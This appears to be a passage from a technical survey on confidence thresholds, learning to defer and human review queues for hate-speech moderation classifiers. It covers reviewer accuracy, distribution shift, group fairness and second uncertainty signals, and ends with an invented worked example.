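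Kivlichan and colleagues acknowledged that real moderators might behave differently. Some newer studies test imperfect reviewers, though not always human ones. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a larger language model takes over the answers a small one is least confident about. Alone, the small model is 92.7% accurate and the larger one is 87.5% accurate. Handing over 10% of answers raises accuracy from the small model's 92.7% to 93.4%, but handing over 50% lowers it to 87.7%.

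By the system formula, the larger model was about 7 percentage points more accurate than the small one on the least confident tenth, but 10 points less accurate on the least confident half. The study does not claim that the small gain in system accuracy from handing over 10% is real. With a more accurate version of the small model, handing 10% to the larger model reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9%. A reviewer who helps today's classifier may therefore lower accuracy once the classifier improves.

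*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports a 60.4% reduction in accepted errors, but no clinician reviewed the deferred cases, so the accuracy of the system with its reviewers is unknown. The system deferred about 1,385 of roughly 5,000 cases, including 861 that the model had got wrong. Perfect reviewers would raise accuracy from 71.5% to about 89%, while reviewers who got 80% of the deferred cases right would raise it to about 83%.

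### People on the cases a model defers

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested people on deferred cases. Participants judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the time and the model 97%. The system deferred the 1% of images on which people were expected to do better than the model, based on past human labels.

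Bondi and colleagues then showed 80 deferred images to 198 people recruited online, who were right 58.4% of the time when given no information about the model. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference from 96%, because these were different people and the researchers had chosen the images so that the model was right on exactly half. But the result shows how misleading reviewers' overall accuracy can be as an estimate of h.

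People also tended to fail on the same images as the model. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images it classified correctly and 50.5% of those it misclassified. The model was right on 57.7% of all deferred images. Weighting the two human figures accordingly gives a human accuracy of about 60%, so human review would have raised accuracy on the deferred images by only about two percentage points.

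People's accuracy depended on what they were shown. Telling them only that the model had deferred raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%, perhaps because they looked more carefully. Showing them the model's prediction lowered accuracy on average. On images that the model got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing. A moderation queue that displays "probably hateful, 62%" beside each post could lower reviewers' accuracy in the same way.

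Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a less encouraging response to a deferral notice. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have any combination of three causes. Each clinician saw three cases without AI, then six with it. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw every prediction. For the other half, the system replaced all the wrong predictions and a few right ones with a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers the treatment decisions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

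| What the clinician saw | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A notice that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding bad predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the notice as a sign that the condition was absent. The rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher than without AI among clinicians who had never used such tools and 2 points higher among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

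The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the increase in missed treatments, which was almost the same in both groups. The comparison between the two groups does not have this problem.

Hate-speech review with one decision per post looks more like the camera study, where the model gave either a full answer or none. A queue that shows some policy labels and withholds others is closer to the clinical study. If moderators using such a queue took a missing label to mean "no violation", they would let more hateful posts through.

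Neither experiment provides much evidence about fatigue. The camera task took 20 to 30 minutes and the clinicians saw nine cases each, while a moderator may read difficult posts for a whole shift. A platform could look for fatigue by comparing moderators' accuracy early and late in a shift on posts with known labels.

### When the queue backs up

A correct review can still come too late. If the rule sends 3,200 posts a day to a team that can read 3,000, the backlog grows by 200 a day, and after a month new posts wait two days for review. While they wait, the platform either leaves possible hate speech online or holds back posts that are mostly acceptable.

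Delays start before the team reaches its limit, because posts arrive unevenly. The simplest queueing model treats the team as one fast reviewer with random arrivals and reading times. The average time from arrival to decision is then

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

When 2,700 posts arrive a day, a team that can review 3,000 finishes each post about 5 minutes after it arrives, on average. At 2,970 posts a day, the average rises to 48 minutes. A threshold that uses all the reviewers' capacity on an average day will therefore cause long delays on busy days.

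*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) includes this congestion in its model of a platform. Its algorithm balances the harm from wrong decisions on unreviewed posts against the harm from delay. It also accounts for the platform getting new labels only for the posts it sends to reviewers. A classifier retrained on those labels alone would learn little about its confident mistakes.

### When learning to defer makes different choices

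Confidence shows how likely the model is to be wrong, but not whether a person would do better. Learning to defer estimates both. Let h(x) be the probability that a reviewer labels post x correctly and c(x) the model's calibrated confidence. With E as the cost of an error and R as the cost of a review, reviewing the post is cheaper when

h(x) − c(x) > R / E

If reviewers are equally accurate on every post, h(x) is a constant h and the rule becomes c(x) < h − R / E. This is still the confidence rule, so posts go to review in the same order, but the threshold is lower than Chow's. If a review costs $0.50 and an error costs $10, reviewers who are right 85% of the time would lower the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80.

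The order of review changes when reviewers are better at some posts than others. Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.70 on a sarcastic post that reviewers label correctly 60% of the time, and 0.85 on a post with a local slur that they label correctly 99% of the time. The confidence rule sends the sarcastic post to review first, which lowers expected accuracy on it by 10 percentage points. Learning to defer sends the post with the slur first, which raises expected accuracy on it by 14 points.

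In a simple version, Bondi and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds on the model's score. For each pair, they replaced the model's answers between the thresholds with past human labels, and they kept the pair that gave the highest accuracy within a limit on deferrals. This rule accounts for human errors but can't treat two images with the same score differently. More general methods can use the input itself. Bondi and colleagues cite Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), who deferred selectively to improve both accuracy and fairness, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who trained prediction and deferral together.

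The potential gain can be large. In the camera data, choosing the correct answer whenever either the person or the model gave it would have produced 99.4% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for the model alone. This is an upper limit, because no real rule can always predict which of them will be right.

Learning to defer also needs more data than the confidence rule. The platform has to collect reviewers' decisions on the same posts as the model's, along with a more reliable label to judge both, and update the estimates as reviewers change. The decisions should come from the actual review screen. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians were 62% accurate on the deferred decisions without AI, but only 55% accurate when they saw the deferral notice. A rule fitted to their decisions without AI would have overestimated their accuracy.

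## Inputs that confidence misjudges

A platform tunes its threshold on existing posts and then applies it to new ones. If the new posts differ from the old ones, confidence can fall, sending more posts to review than the staff can read. Confidence can also stay high while the classifier makes mistakes, so those mistakes never reach a reviewer. An overflowing queue is expensive, but staff can easily see it, while confident mistakes can continue for months before anyone notices.

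### When the queue overflows

The two rules in the study by Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues sent these shares of the test posts to review when their thresholds were tuned on clean English.

| Version of the posts | Confidence rule | Two-threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| English | 19.7% | 13.8% |
| Code-mixed Tamil-English | 41.7% | 29.7% |
| Tamil | 78.6% | 63.7% |

Under the confidence rule, the review rate doubled on code-mixed posts and quadrupled on Tamil posts. The review rate under the two-threshold rule started lower but grew slightly more in relative terms, so the growth comes from the classifier's scores and not from the choice of rule. The classifier was trained on English, and unfamiliar text pushed many of its scores towards the middle.

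If reviewers can read 25% of all posts, the confidence rule sends them more than they can read once about 24% of posts are code-mixed, or about 9% are in Tamil. Lowering the threshold would bring the review rate for code-mixed posts back to 19.7%, but only by letting the classifier decide more than half of the code-mixed posts that now go to reviewers. The study did not measure how many of those the classifier labels correctly.

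Most of the extra review goes to acceptable posts. Under the two-threshold rule, 34% of the acceptable posts that the system allowed in English went to review in their code-mixed form. The team's published rates for such changes imply that review of acceptable posts rose from about 16% in English to 40% in code-mixed form, while review of hateful posts rose from about 11% to 19%. The team warns that this could concentrate scrutiny and delay on communities that mix languages, but did not measure the effect on any community.

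### Confident errors

The same study also shows the opposite failure. The team tested MetaHateBERT, an existing hate-speech classifier, without training it further, and tuned a two-threshold rule for it on clean English. On code-mixed posts, its false-flag rate rose from 2.9% to 43.6%. Its review rate hardly changed, from 46.3% to 44.3%, so a platform that monitored only the length of its queue would have seen nothing unusual. The search considered no upper threshold below 0.80, so the wrongly flagged posts all had a confidence of at least 0.80.

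In *PolyRoute*, Khan and K S (2026) counted confident errors by models that send customer-support messages to one of three departments: billing, technical or other. The test set has 322 messages in 12 languages.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Errors with confidence of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| English model, as released | 61.2% | 125 | 0 |
| English model, fine-tuned | 73.6% | 85 | 36 |
| Multilingual model, as released | 77.3% | 73 | 17 |
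| Multilingual model, fine-tuned on all 12 languages | 96.6% | 11 | 6 |

The English model was wrong most often, but a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have sent all its errors to review. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy by 12 percentage points but produced 36 errors that the same threshold would have let through. Improving a classifier can therefore shrink an overloaded review queue while introducing confident errors that reviewers never see.

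The released multilingual model's 17 confident errors make up 5% of all messages. Sending the least confident fifth of messages, about 64, to review would catch about 30 of the model's 73 errors. Its accuracy would rise only from 77.3% on all messages to 83.3% on the rest. The best fine-tuned model got 16 of the 17 confidently misjudged messages right, so they were not hopelessly ambiguous.

That model also made confident errors. One Korean message reported that the payment system threw an exception while checking a card. It belonged with the technical department, but the model sent it to billing with a confidence of 0.98, probably because of the words about payment. Catching this error would require a threshold above 0.98, which would also send many correct decisions to review because the model's average confidence was 0.977.

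More than half of this model's errors were confident, compared with less than a quarter for the released multilingual model, but these confident errors made up only 2% of all messages. A high share of confident errors can mean that the model no longer makes the easy errors, so a platform should compare the number of confident errors with the number of automatic decisions.

These counts show that confident errors occur, but they don't measure how common such errors are in moderation. A language model wrote all the messages and labels, and sorting support requests by topic is easier than judging hate speech.

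### Different groups under one threshold

Confidence can also be differently distributed across groups of posts that the platform expected. A group's coverage is the share of its posts with confidence at or above the threshold. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) prove in *The Margin Knows the Background* that all groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if confidence is statistically independent of group. Overall coverage is a weighted average of the groups' coverages, so it equals the lowest group's coverage only if all groups have equal coverage. If they do at every threshold, confidence has the same distribution in every group and is therefore independent of group.

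One study tested three models on Waterbirds, a set of images that place land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. Each combination of bird and background is a group. With a threshold aimed at 80% coverage, the least-covered group fell 13, 22 and 16 percentage points below overall coverage for the three models. Swapping the backgrounds changed the scores, which shows that confidence partly measured whether bird and background matched. The score was the margin between two classes, so the result applies directly to the confidence rule.

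Using the highest raw class score instead of the margin cut the gaps to 4 to 6 points, but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second image collection, it raised the error rate of the worst group by 5 to 7 points. Sahoo and colleagues also tested a margin with random noise added. Noise makes coverage more equal too, because it weakens the link between the score and everything else. A fairer score is therefore useful only if it gives fewer errors than noise at the same gap.

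A platform can check for unequal coverage without knowing which posts are harmful. Let q be the probability that a random post from the group has higher confidence than a random post from outside it. Sahoo and colleagues show that the group's average shortfall in coverage, across all levels of overall coverage, is

(1 − group's share of posts) × (0.5 − q)

If a group accounts for 10% of posts and q is 0.35, the average shortfall is 13.5 percentage points. The shortfall at the platform's own threshold may be larger or smaller.

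*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups. But unequal review is not always unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) describes models that predict pupils' performance on maths questions. At 80% coverage, they abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for each gender, but on 15% to 18% for younger pupils and 22% to 29% for older ones. The study suggests this is probably because older pupils get harder questions. If so, equal review rates would leave more errors among the older pupils.

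Unequal error rates are a more serious problem. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that abstention often helps most for the groups on which the classifier is already accurate. To explain this, they score each answer by its confidence, with a positive sign if it is correct and a negative sign if it is wrong, so that zero means complete uncertainty. A threshold removes the answers near zero and keeps those at both ends, so if a group has many confident errors, many remain after abstention.

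Suppose the classifier gets 60 of a group's 100 posts right, and 40 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones are above the threshold. Accuracy among the automatic decisions is then 40 out of 70, or 57%, lower than the 60% without review. If a group's signed values form a bell curve, raising the threshold increases accuracy when the classifier is right more than half the time and reduces it when the classifier is wrong more than half the time.

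Jones and colleagues found that when a classifier labelled hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as abstention increased. In a task on pairs of sentences, halving coverage raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. In a task on online comments, the worst group's accuracy showed small rises and falls.

### The May 2026 toxicity study

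*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) examined the same problem with 200,000 news-site comments from the Civil Comments collection. The classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model. Of the 20,000 test comments, 18,217 mentioned no identity group. The eight identity groups in the results had 83 to 566 comments each.

The classifier looked well calibrated overall, with a calibration error of 0.013. The error was 0.010 on comments that mentioned no group, but it ranged from 0.039 to 0.144 in the eight groups. Small samples exaggerate this difference. If ten comments each have an 80% chance of a correct label, the observed accuracy will miss 80% by about 10 points on average, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. The highest error, 0.144, was for the smallest group, comments that mention Jewish people.

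Surana then applied the confidence rule at several levels of coverage. The last four columns show how many percentage points higher the error rate was for comments that mentioned each group than for comments that mentioned none.

| Coverage | Overall error rate | White | Muslim | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | +19.9 | +9.3 | +3.6 | +5.1 |
| 90% | 2.41% | +13.1 | +2.2 | +2.0 | +0.9 |
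| 80% | 1.26% | +13.5 | +0.8 | +1.1 | −0.2 |
| 70% | 0.75% | +11.4 | +3.7 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

Abstention almost closed the gaps for comments that mentioned women or men. For comments that mentioned white people, the gap shrank by less than half while the overall error rate fell by a factor of seven.

Comments in the Muslim column may also have been sent to human review disproportionately often. Their error rate roughly doubled as coverage fell from 80% to 70%. With one threshold for everyone, raising it can't add errors, so the rate could double only if the number of automatic decisions in the group fell by more than half. Total coverage fell by only an eighth. However, the numbers are small, and the change may be due to two or three errors.

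At 70% coverage, most of the remaining errors are likely to be toxic comments that the classifier confidently allowed. Surana instead attributes the lasting gap to harmless comments that it confidently flagged, such as "His skin is white like the Clintons", which scored 0.91. But only 0.5% of harmless comments that mentioned white people scored above 0.9, as did only one of the study's five examples. The threshold at 70% coverage was also probably around 0.95 or higher, because the classifier was right on about 95% of the additional comments it would decide at 80% coverage. A platform needs the false-allow and false-flag rates for each group to know which problem it has.

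Two training methods intended to make the classifier fairer led it to flag harmless comments with high confidence. One gave more weight to comments from rare groups. The other, group DRO, repeatedly raised the weight of the group with the highest training loss. The share of harmless comments about white people that scored above 0.9 rose to 10.4% with the first method and 9.3% with the second. With group DRO, the overall error rate also rose as the system abstained more.

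By contrast, Jones and colleagues had found that abstention improved accuracy for every group after training with group DRO. The results may differ because the method hardly shifted weight to the small groups in Surana's version. Comments that mentioned no group kept 83% of the training weight, not far below their 91% share of the test comments. Because the results conflict, a team can't assume that either will hold for its own classifier.

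Setting a separate confidence threshold for each group is another option, but it can sharply reduce coverage. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, group thresholds cut violations of the error limit from 9–11% to zero on a set of exam questions, but coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold for all groups.

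### Content on which people disagree

Even careful readers disagree about some posts. A platform might expect its classifier to be unsure about them and send them to human review. Yadav (2026) tested this in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* with a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text.

Yadav used 142,658 comments, again from Civil Comments, with extra sampling of comments that divided raters. Civil Comments records the share of raters who called each comment toxic. Yadav measured disagreement by the entropy of that share, which is zero when all raters agree and highest when they split evenly, and counted the quarter of comments with the highest entropy as contested. Yadav then measured how often a contested comment had lower confidence than an uncontested one.

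The model's uncertainty matched human disagreement 46% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The rank correlation between the two was −0.04, which is close to no relationship. Yadav's warning that uncertainty can run opposite to disagreement is therefore true of individual comments but too strong as a general claim. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the same model's uncertainty matched disagreement 56% of the time. One comment, "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", scored 0.96, although only 59% of raters called it toxic.

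Specialized toxicity classifiers did better on the 435 comments, at 65% to 77%, though several had trained on this collection. Yadav also averaged the commercial model's uncertainty over six narrower questions, about insults, threats and similar categories. This average identified contested comments 75% of the time on the main data, but only 52% on a second dataset about hate speech.

Even an excellent classifier can be confident about contested comments, because most training sets keep only the majority's label. The classifier's score therefore estimates how likely that label is to be "toxic", rather than the share of people who would object to the comment. If 59% of a large pool of raters would call a comment toxic, its majority label is almost certainly "toxic", and a classifier that predicts majority labels perfectly should give it a score near 1.

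Review for errors and review for value judgements therefore call for different posts, and the posts most worth reviewing on cost grounds are not the most contested ones. Yadav illustrates this with a cost of 5 for allowing a toxic comment, 1 for flagging an acceptable one and 0.5 for a review, and treats the share of raters who call a comment toxic as the probability that it is. If raters split evenly, flagging has an average cost of 0.5, the same as review, so review doesn't lower the cost. If one rater in six calls the comment toxic, allowing and flagging both have an average cost of 0.83, and review lowers the cost by 0.33.

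Confidence worked fairly well for this cost-based review, but partly by luck. The model overstated toxicity. When it gave a comment a raw score of 0.5, only about 24% of raters called the comment toxic, which is close to the one-in-six point where review saves most. A different cost ratio or a recalibrated model could remove the advantage.

The two kinds of review also need different procedures. A reviewer looking for errors applies a settled policy, and the platform can measure how often the answer is right. For the comment that 59% of raters called toxic, two randomly chosen reviewers would agree only about 52% of the time, so if one person reviews it, the outcome depends heavily on who that person is. Such posts need several reviewers or a policy decision that covers similar cases. The platform also has to find them by means other than low confidence, such as user appeals or a sample that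 several people label.

### Monitoring after deployment

The review rate is the quickest check because it needs no labels. On 10,000 posts a day with a normal rate of 20%, chance alone moves the rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so a jump to 22% is a clear signal. The rate would have revealed the overflow on Tamil posts but not MetaHateBERT's wrongful flags. A platform should also track the shares of posts it allows and flags, which would probably have shown a change, but not whether a rise in flags came from more hate speech or more mistakes.

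To find confident errors, a platform needs to label a random sample of automatic decisions. Labels from the review queue won't reveal these errors, because every post in the queue had low confidence. In the invented batch of 1,000 posts, 10 of the 666 allowed posts were harmful, or 1.5%. The platform would need to label about 520 allowed posts to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It would also need a separate sample of flagged posts. The labellers shouldn't see the model's answer, since it can sway them.

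Checking a random sample is slow and can miss rare failures. If one allowed post in 5,000 belongs to a new kind of abuse, a sample of 520 has only about a 10% chance of including one. If each sampled post gets one label, ordinary disagreement between labellers also looks like model error, or goes unnoticed when the labeller agrees with the model.

The sampled labels can also show whether confidence still ranks decisions correctly. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) recommends dividing decisions into confidence bands and checking that accuracy rises from each band to the next. If no band is more accurate than the decisions above it as a whole, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy among automatic decisions. Otherwise, some increases in the threshold will lower it. In a test on 10,000 hospital cases, accuracy rose steadily from 23% in the lowest of five bands to 94% in the highest.

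Doku recommends this check on held-out data before deployment, but that data can't show changes that come later. In an experiment with film ratings, confidence depended on how many earlier ratings the system had. When the test ratings came from a later period than the training ratings, setting aside the least certain 10% of predictions reduced the error, but setting aside 25% raised it above the level with no abstention. That measure of confidence is not a class probability, so the result only suggests a similar risk in moderation, where a classifier may have been trained on many examples of a word whose meaning has since changed.

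Reporting results by language and group reveals problems that don't show up in the totals. If Tamil posts grow from nothing to 1% of traffic, the confidence rule's overall review rate rises only from 19.7% to 20.3%, even though reviewers receive 79% of the Tamil posts. Reporting false allows and false flags in the same way requires enough labels in each group. Sahoo and colleagues report a group's error rate only if the system automatically decided at least 25 of that group's examples. Even then the estimate is rough, since the true error rate could still be 11% if all 25 decisions were correct.

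A breakdown covers only the groups someone defined, and it depends on sorting posts correctly. In the tests by Khan and K S, an automatic router sent 9 of the 28 messages filed under Turkish to the English model, although at least two of the 28 appear to have been in English. Code-mixed posts are especially easy to assign to the wrong language. Surana assigned each comment to the first identity it mentioned, so a problem specific to comments about black women, for instance, would not appear separately. Grouping posts by what they mention also does not measure how the system treats the people who write them.

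Retuning the threshold on fresh labels restores the intended error rates if confidence still ranks the new posts well. The labels should come from allowed, flagged and reviewed posts, weighted by how common each type is, and they are subject to the same sampling error as the original tuning. Retuning also shows how much review the current classifier needs to stay within its error limits. If reviewers can't read that many posts, changing the threshold can't solve the problem. A new threshold averaged over all posts can still leave one language or group with far more errors than others, and it starts to go out of date as soon as users change how they write.

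## Adding a second signal

The confidence rule can send a confident error to a reviewer only if it also sends every post the classifier was less sure about. A second signal, such as another model's answer, can flag that error without flagging most of the other posts. Many candidate signals can't do this because they only repeat information already in the confidence score.

### What the signal has to add

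At a fixed review rate, a second signal changes the result only if it changes the order in which posts go to review. Entropy and variance don't change this order, since both are functions of p. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) shows that the best order follows the ratio of how common similar posts are among the classifier's right answers to how common they are among its wrong ones. Any score that rises with this ratio gives the same order.

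A second signal improves the order of the review queue only if it separates right answers from wrong ones among posts with the same confidence. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 3% of posts with a confidence near 0.97, and the signal passes its own threshold on a tenth of these posts, which are then flagged. If the classifier is also wrong on 3% of the flagged posts, the signal adds nothing at this level of confidence, even if it flags errors more often than correct answers overall. If the classifier is wrong on 20% of them, its error rate on the unflagged posts is only 1.1%, so the platform can use the signal to choose which confident posts to review. A platform can test this on labelled posts before it builds anything.

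### Spread across models or runs

An ensemble produces one score per model, and Monte Carlo dropout produces one per run. The average of these scores can replace p in the confidence rule, which may improve the first signal without adding a second. The second signal is the spread around the average. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) lists several measures of it for text classification, including BALD:

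BALD = entropy of the average score − average entropy of the scores

If four models all score a post at 0.10, BALD is zero. If three score it at 0.01 and one at 0.37, the average score is still 0.10 and the confidence is still 0.90, but BALD is 0.12 nats.

Spread detects gaps in what the models have learned. Kivlichan and colleagues distinguish this model uncertainty from data uncertainty, which arises when people read the same comment differently. Their examples of model uncertainty are misspellings and new words missing from the training data. Spread doesn't detect mistakes that all the models share. If a word was harmless in all the training posts, every member of the ensemble may confidently allow a post that uses it as a slur.

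Ensembles and dropout both take a lot of computation. An ensemble requires storing and running several trained models, while dropout requires running one model many times. *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (2022) recommends keeping plain softmax as an option where computing power is limited. Programming is less of an obstacle, because the Python package presented in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) converts existing models into ensembles and other uncertainty-aware versions.

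### Distance from the training data

A neural network turns each post into a list of numbers, its features, before the last layer computes the score. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a post's features h lie from the nearest class average:

distance = smallest value over the two classes of (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average of the class's training features and Σ is their covariance matrix, which adjusts for how much the features normally vary together. A nearest-neighbour version measures the distance to the k-th closest training post. Both methods need only the model run that produced the score. *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (2026), which screens notes for suspected HIV, includes a Mahalanobis method to avoid running the model repeatedly with dropout or storing ten models.

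Distance detects unfamiliar posts, but the classifier doesn't always get those wrong. It may correctly label a harmless code-mixed post that is far from the English training data. It can also mislabel a hateful post in ordinary English, which distance may miss because the post is close to that data. Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested two other feature-based scores on photographs in 200 familiar classes in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. With either score, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one about 48% of the time, which is no better than chance.

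Heng and Soh changed the comparison to relate distance to errors, by grouping the features of correctly classified and misclassified training examples separately and measuring a new example's distance to each group. In the nearest-neighbour version, the score is the logarithm of the distance to the misclassified group minus the logarithm of the distance to the correctly classified group. A post at distance 2 from the correctly classified group and 1 from the misclassified group scores ln(1/2), or −0.69, which counts towards sending it to review.

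This method needs enough errors to learn from. Heng and Soh found that 25 to 50 neighbours worked best, but a classifier with a 5% error rate makes only 50 errors on 1,000 labelled posts, so the nearest neighbours would include at least half of them. The Mahalanobis version needs even more errors, because with 768 features, a common number for BERT models, 50 examples are too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix.

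### A different model

Another approach is to run a second, differently built model on every post and review the posts on which the two labels differ. This can expose mistakes that come from one model's design or training data. Suppose the first model is right on 95% of posts and the second on 85%, with independent errors. They would disagree on 18.5% of posts. Reviewing those would catch 85% of the first model's errors, but more than three quarters of the reviews would go to posts that the first model had labeled correctly. Real models often share training data and therefore mistakes, so reviewers would usually catch a smaller share of the errors.

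A second model that keeps changing its own answer also creates disagreement. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026), which concerns passing questions from a weak model to a strong one, subtracts that part. With two classes and one weak answer, let d be the probability that a sampled strong answer differs from the weak one. Two strong answers differ from each other with probability 2d(1 − d), so the corrected score is

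d − 2d(1 − d) = d(2d − 1)

If the strong model contradicts the weak one 90% of the time, the score is 0.72. At 50%, the score is zero because the strong model's answers are random.

### A different version of the post

The disagreement rule of Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues runs the same model on a code-mixed version of each post and checks whether the action changes. It detects decisions that depend on wording but misses errors that the model repeats on the rewritten text. The action changed for 91% of the hateful posts that the two-threshold rule wrongly allowed in English, but for only 33% of the acceptable posts that it wrongly flagged. The difference arose because code-mixing tended to lead to stricter actions.

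A bad rewrite can also change the meaning and cause disagreement even when the first action was right. The second version could come from translation, transliteration or standardized spelling. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues already had both versions and did not measure the cost of producing one. Translating with a language model could easily cost more than the classification.

### A trained rejector

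A platform can also train a function whose only job is to decide what to review. Rabanser cites SelectiveNet, a network that learns to classify and reject at the same time. Cortes and colleagues likewise train their rejection function, r, together with the classifier, h. With the cost of an error set to 1 and the cost of a review to R, each post costs

- 1 if r(x) > 0 and the label is wrong;
- R if r(x) ≤ 0, because the post goes to review;
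- 0 otherwise.

They build the pair by boosting, which adds up many simple rules. One kind of rule, an abstention stump, splits a single feature at two points and assigns "allow", "flag" and "review" to the three resulting ranges, in any order. Each round adds weight to the rule that most reduces a smoothed version of the total cost.

A rejector can learn to detect any pattern of errors that appears in its training data, but no others. It adds little computation if it reuses the classifier's features. Its training also uses the review cost R, so a platform that changes R has to retrain the rejector.

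### The case for a rejector, and the reply

Cortes and colleagues argue that thresholding a classifier's own output, h(x), is too restrictive when the classifier comes from a limited family. This confidence rule is the special case of a rejection function r in which r(x) = |h(x)| − γ, where γ is the threshold, so h limits which sets of inputs the rule can send to review.

In an invented version of their straight-line example, posts are spread evenly along one feature from 0 to 10. Half of the posts below 2 are harmful, all those from 2 to 6 are acceptable, and all those above 6 are harmful. The best linear classifier splits the line at 6 and misclassifies the harmful posts below 2, which are 10% of all posts. Confidence grows with distance from 6, so a confidence threshold sends the posts nearest 6 to review first, although they are all classified correctly. With R = 0.2, the best confidence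 threshold sends no posts to review, and the average loss is 0.10 per post. A stump that sends every post below 2 to review has an average loss of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

The reply is that the score is at fault here, not thresholding. The true probability of harm is 0.5 below 2, 0 from 2 to 6, and 1 above 6. A confidence threshold on those probabilities sends exactly the posts below 2 to review. This is Chow's rule, which Cortes and colleagues themselves give as the best solution when the true probabilities are known. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that it is also the best under a limit on risk or coverage. No richer rule can do better if every post costs the same to review and both kinds of error are equally bad. If one kind of error is worse, the rule needs two thresholds on the probability, but still no second signal. If reviewers do better on some posts than others,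 the problem becomes learning to defer.

However, this reply requires the probability to be right for each post, and ordinary calibration guarantees only that it is right on average among posts with the same score. A flexible neural network could learn the pattern in the example, so the original argument is weaker against it than against a straight line. But a network that allows a new slur with a confidence of 0.99 doesn't have the true probability either.

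The reply also applies only to information contained in the post. A translation or a second model's answer comes from the same text, so it would be redundant if p were perfect. User reports and an account's history come from outside the post, so they can help even a classifier that makes the best possible use of the text.

### Reviewing a post if either signal fires

The simplest way to combine the two signals is to send a post to human review if the classifier's confidence is below the threshold or the second signal fires. Suppose the confidence rule selects 200 of 1,000 posts, and the second signal fires on 100, of which 40 are already in the queue. Reviewers then see 200 + 100 − 40 = 260 posts. With the same confidence threshold, this rule can never send fewer than 200 of these posts to review, whatever the second signal is.

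To return the queue to 200 posts, the platform has to lower the confidence threshold until 60 posts leave it. If 15% of the 60 added posts and 8% of the 60 removed posts are misclassified, the platform catches nine more errors but misses about five it would have caught before. If only 5% of the added posts are misclassified, it catches three more and still misses about five.

The disagreement rule works the same way. It sends a post to human review if the two-threshold rule would send either version, or if that rule would allow one version and flag the other. All the code-mixed posts already in the queue stay there, and the review rate rises from 29.7% to 35.5%.

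A system can also use several conditions to trigger review. *DisasterRoute* (2026), which answers multiple-choice questions about images of disasters, sends a question to a second model if any of its conditions holds. In one case, the first model's chosen option conflicted with its estimate of a house's state, which triggered review even though the low-confidence condition was not met. The second model reviewed 710 questions in total, fewer than the sum of the counts for each condition, because some questions met more than one. Review corrected 143 errors and introduced four, for a net gain of 139 right answers.

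Requiring both signals instead can only reduce the number of reviews. In *When in Doubt, Consult*, Alajmi and Pergola (2025) require both low confidence and a small margin between the top two classes when sorting sexist posts into several categories. With two classes, they use confidence alone because the margin would add no information.

### Eight posts

In this invented example, a second model labels the same posts as the first. Post 3 contains a misspelled slur that the first model doesn't recognize.

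| Post | Score p | Confidence | First model | Second model | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | flag | flag | harmful |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 | allow | allow | acceptable |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.97 | allow | flag | harmful |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | allow | flag | acceptable |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.92 | flag | flag | harmful |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | allow | allow | acceptable |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.70 | allow | allow | acceptable |
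| 8 | 0.55 | 0.55 | flag | allow | acceptable |

The combined rule below sends a post to human review if the first model's confidence is under the threshold or the two models' labels differ. The second model runs only on posts that pass the confidence threshold, since the others go to review anyway.

| Rule | Posts reviewed | Wrong automatic decisions | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, threshold 0.90 | 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 8 |
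| Confidence, threshold 0.975 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Combined, threshold 0.90 | 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 0 | 13 |
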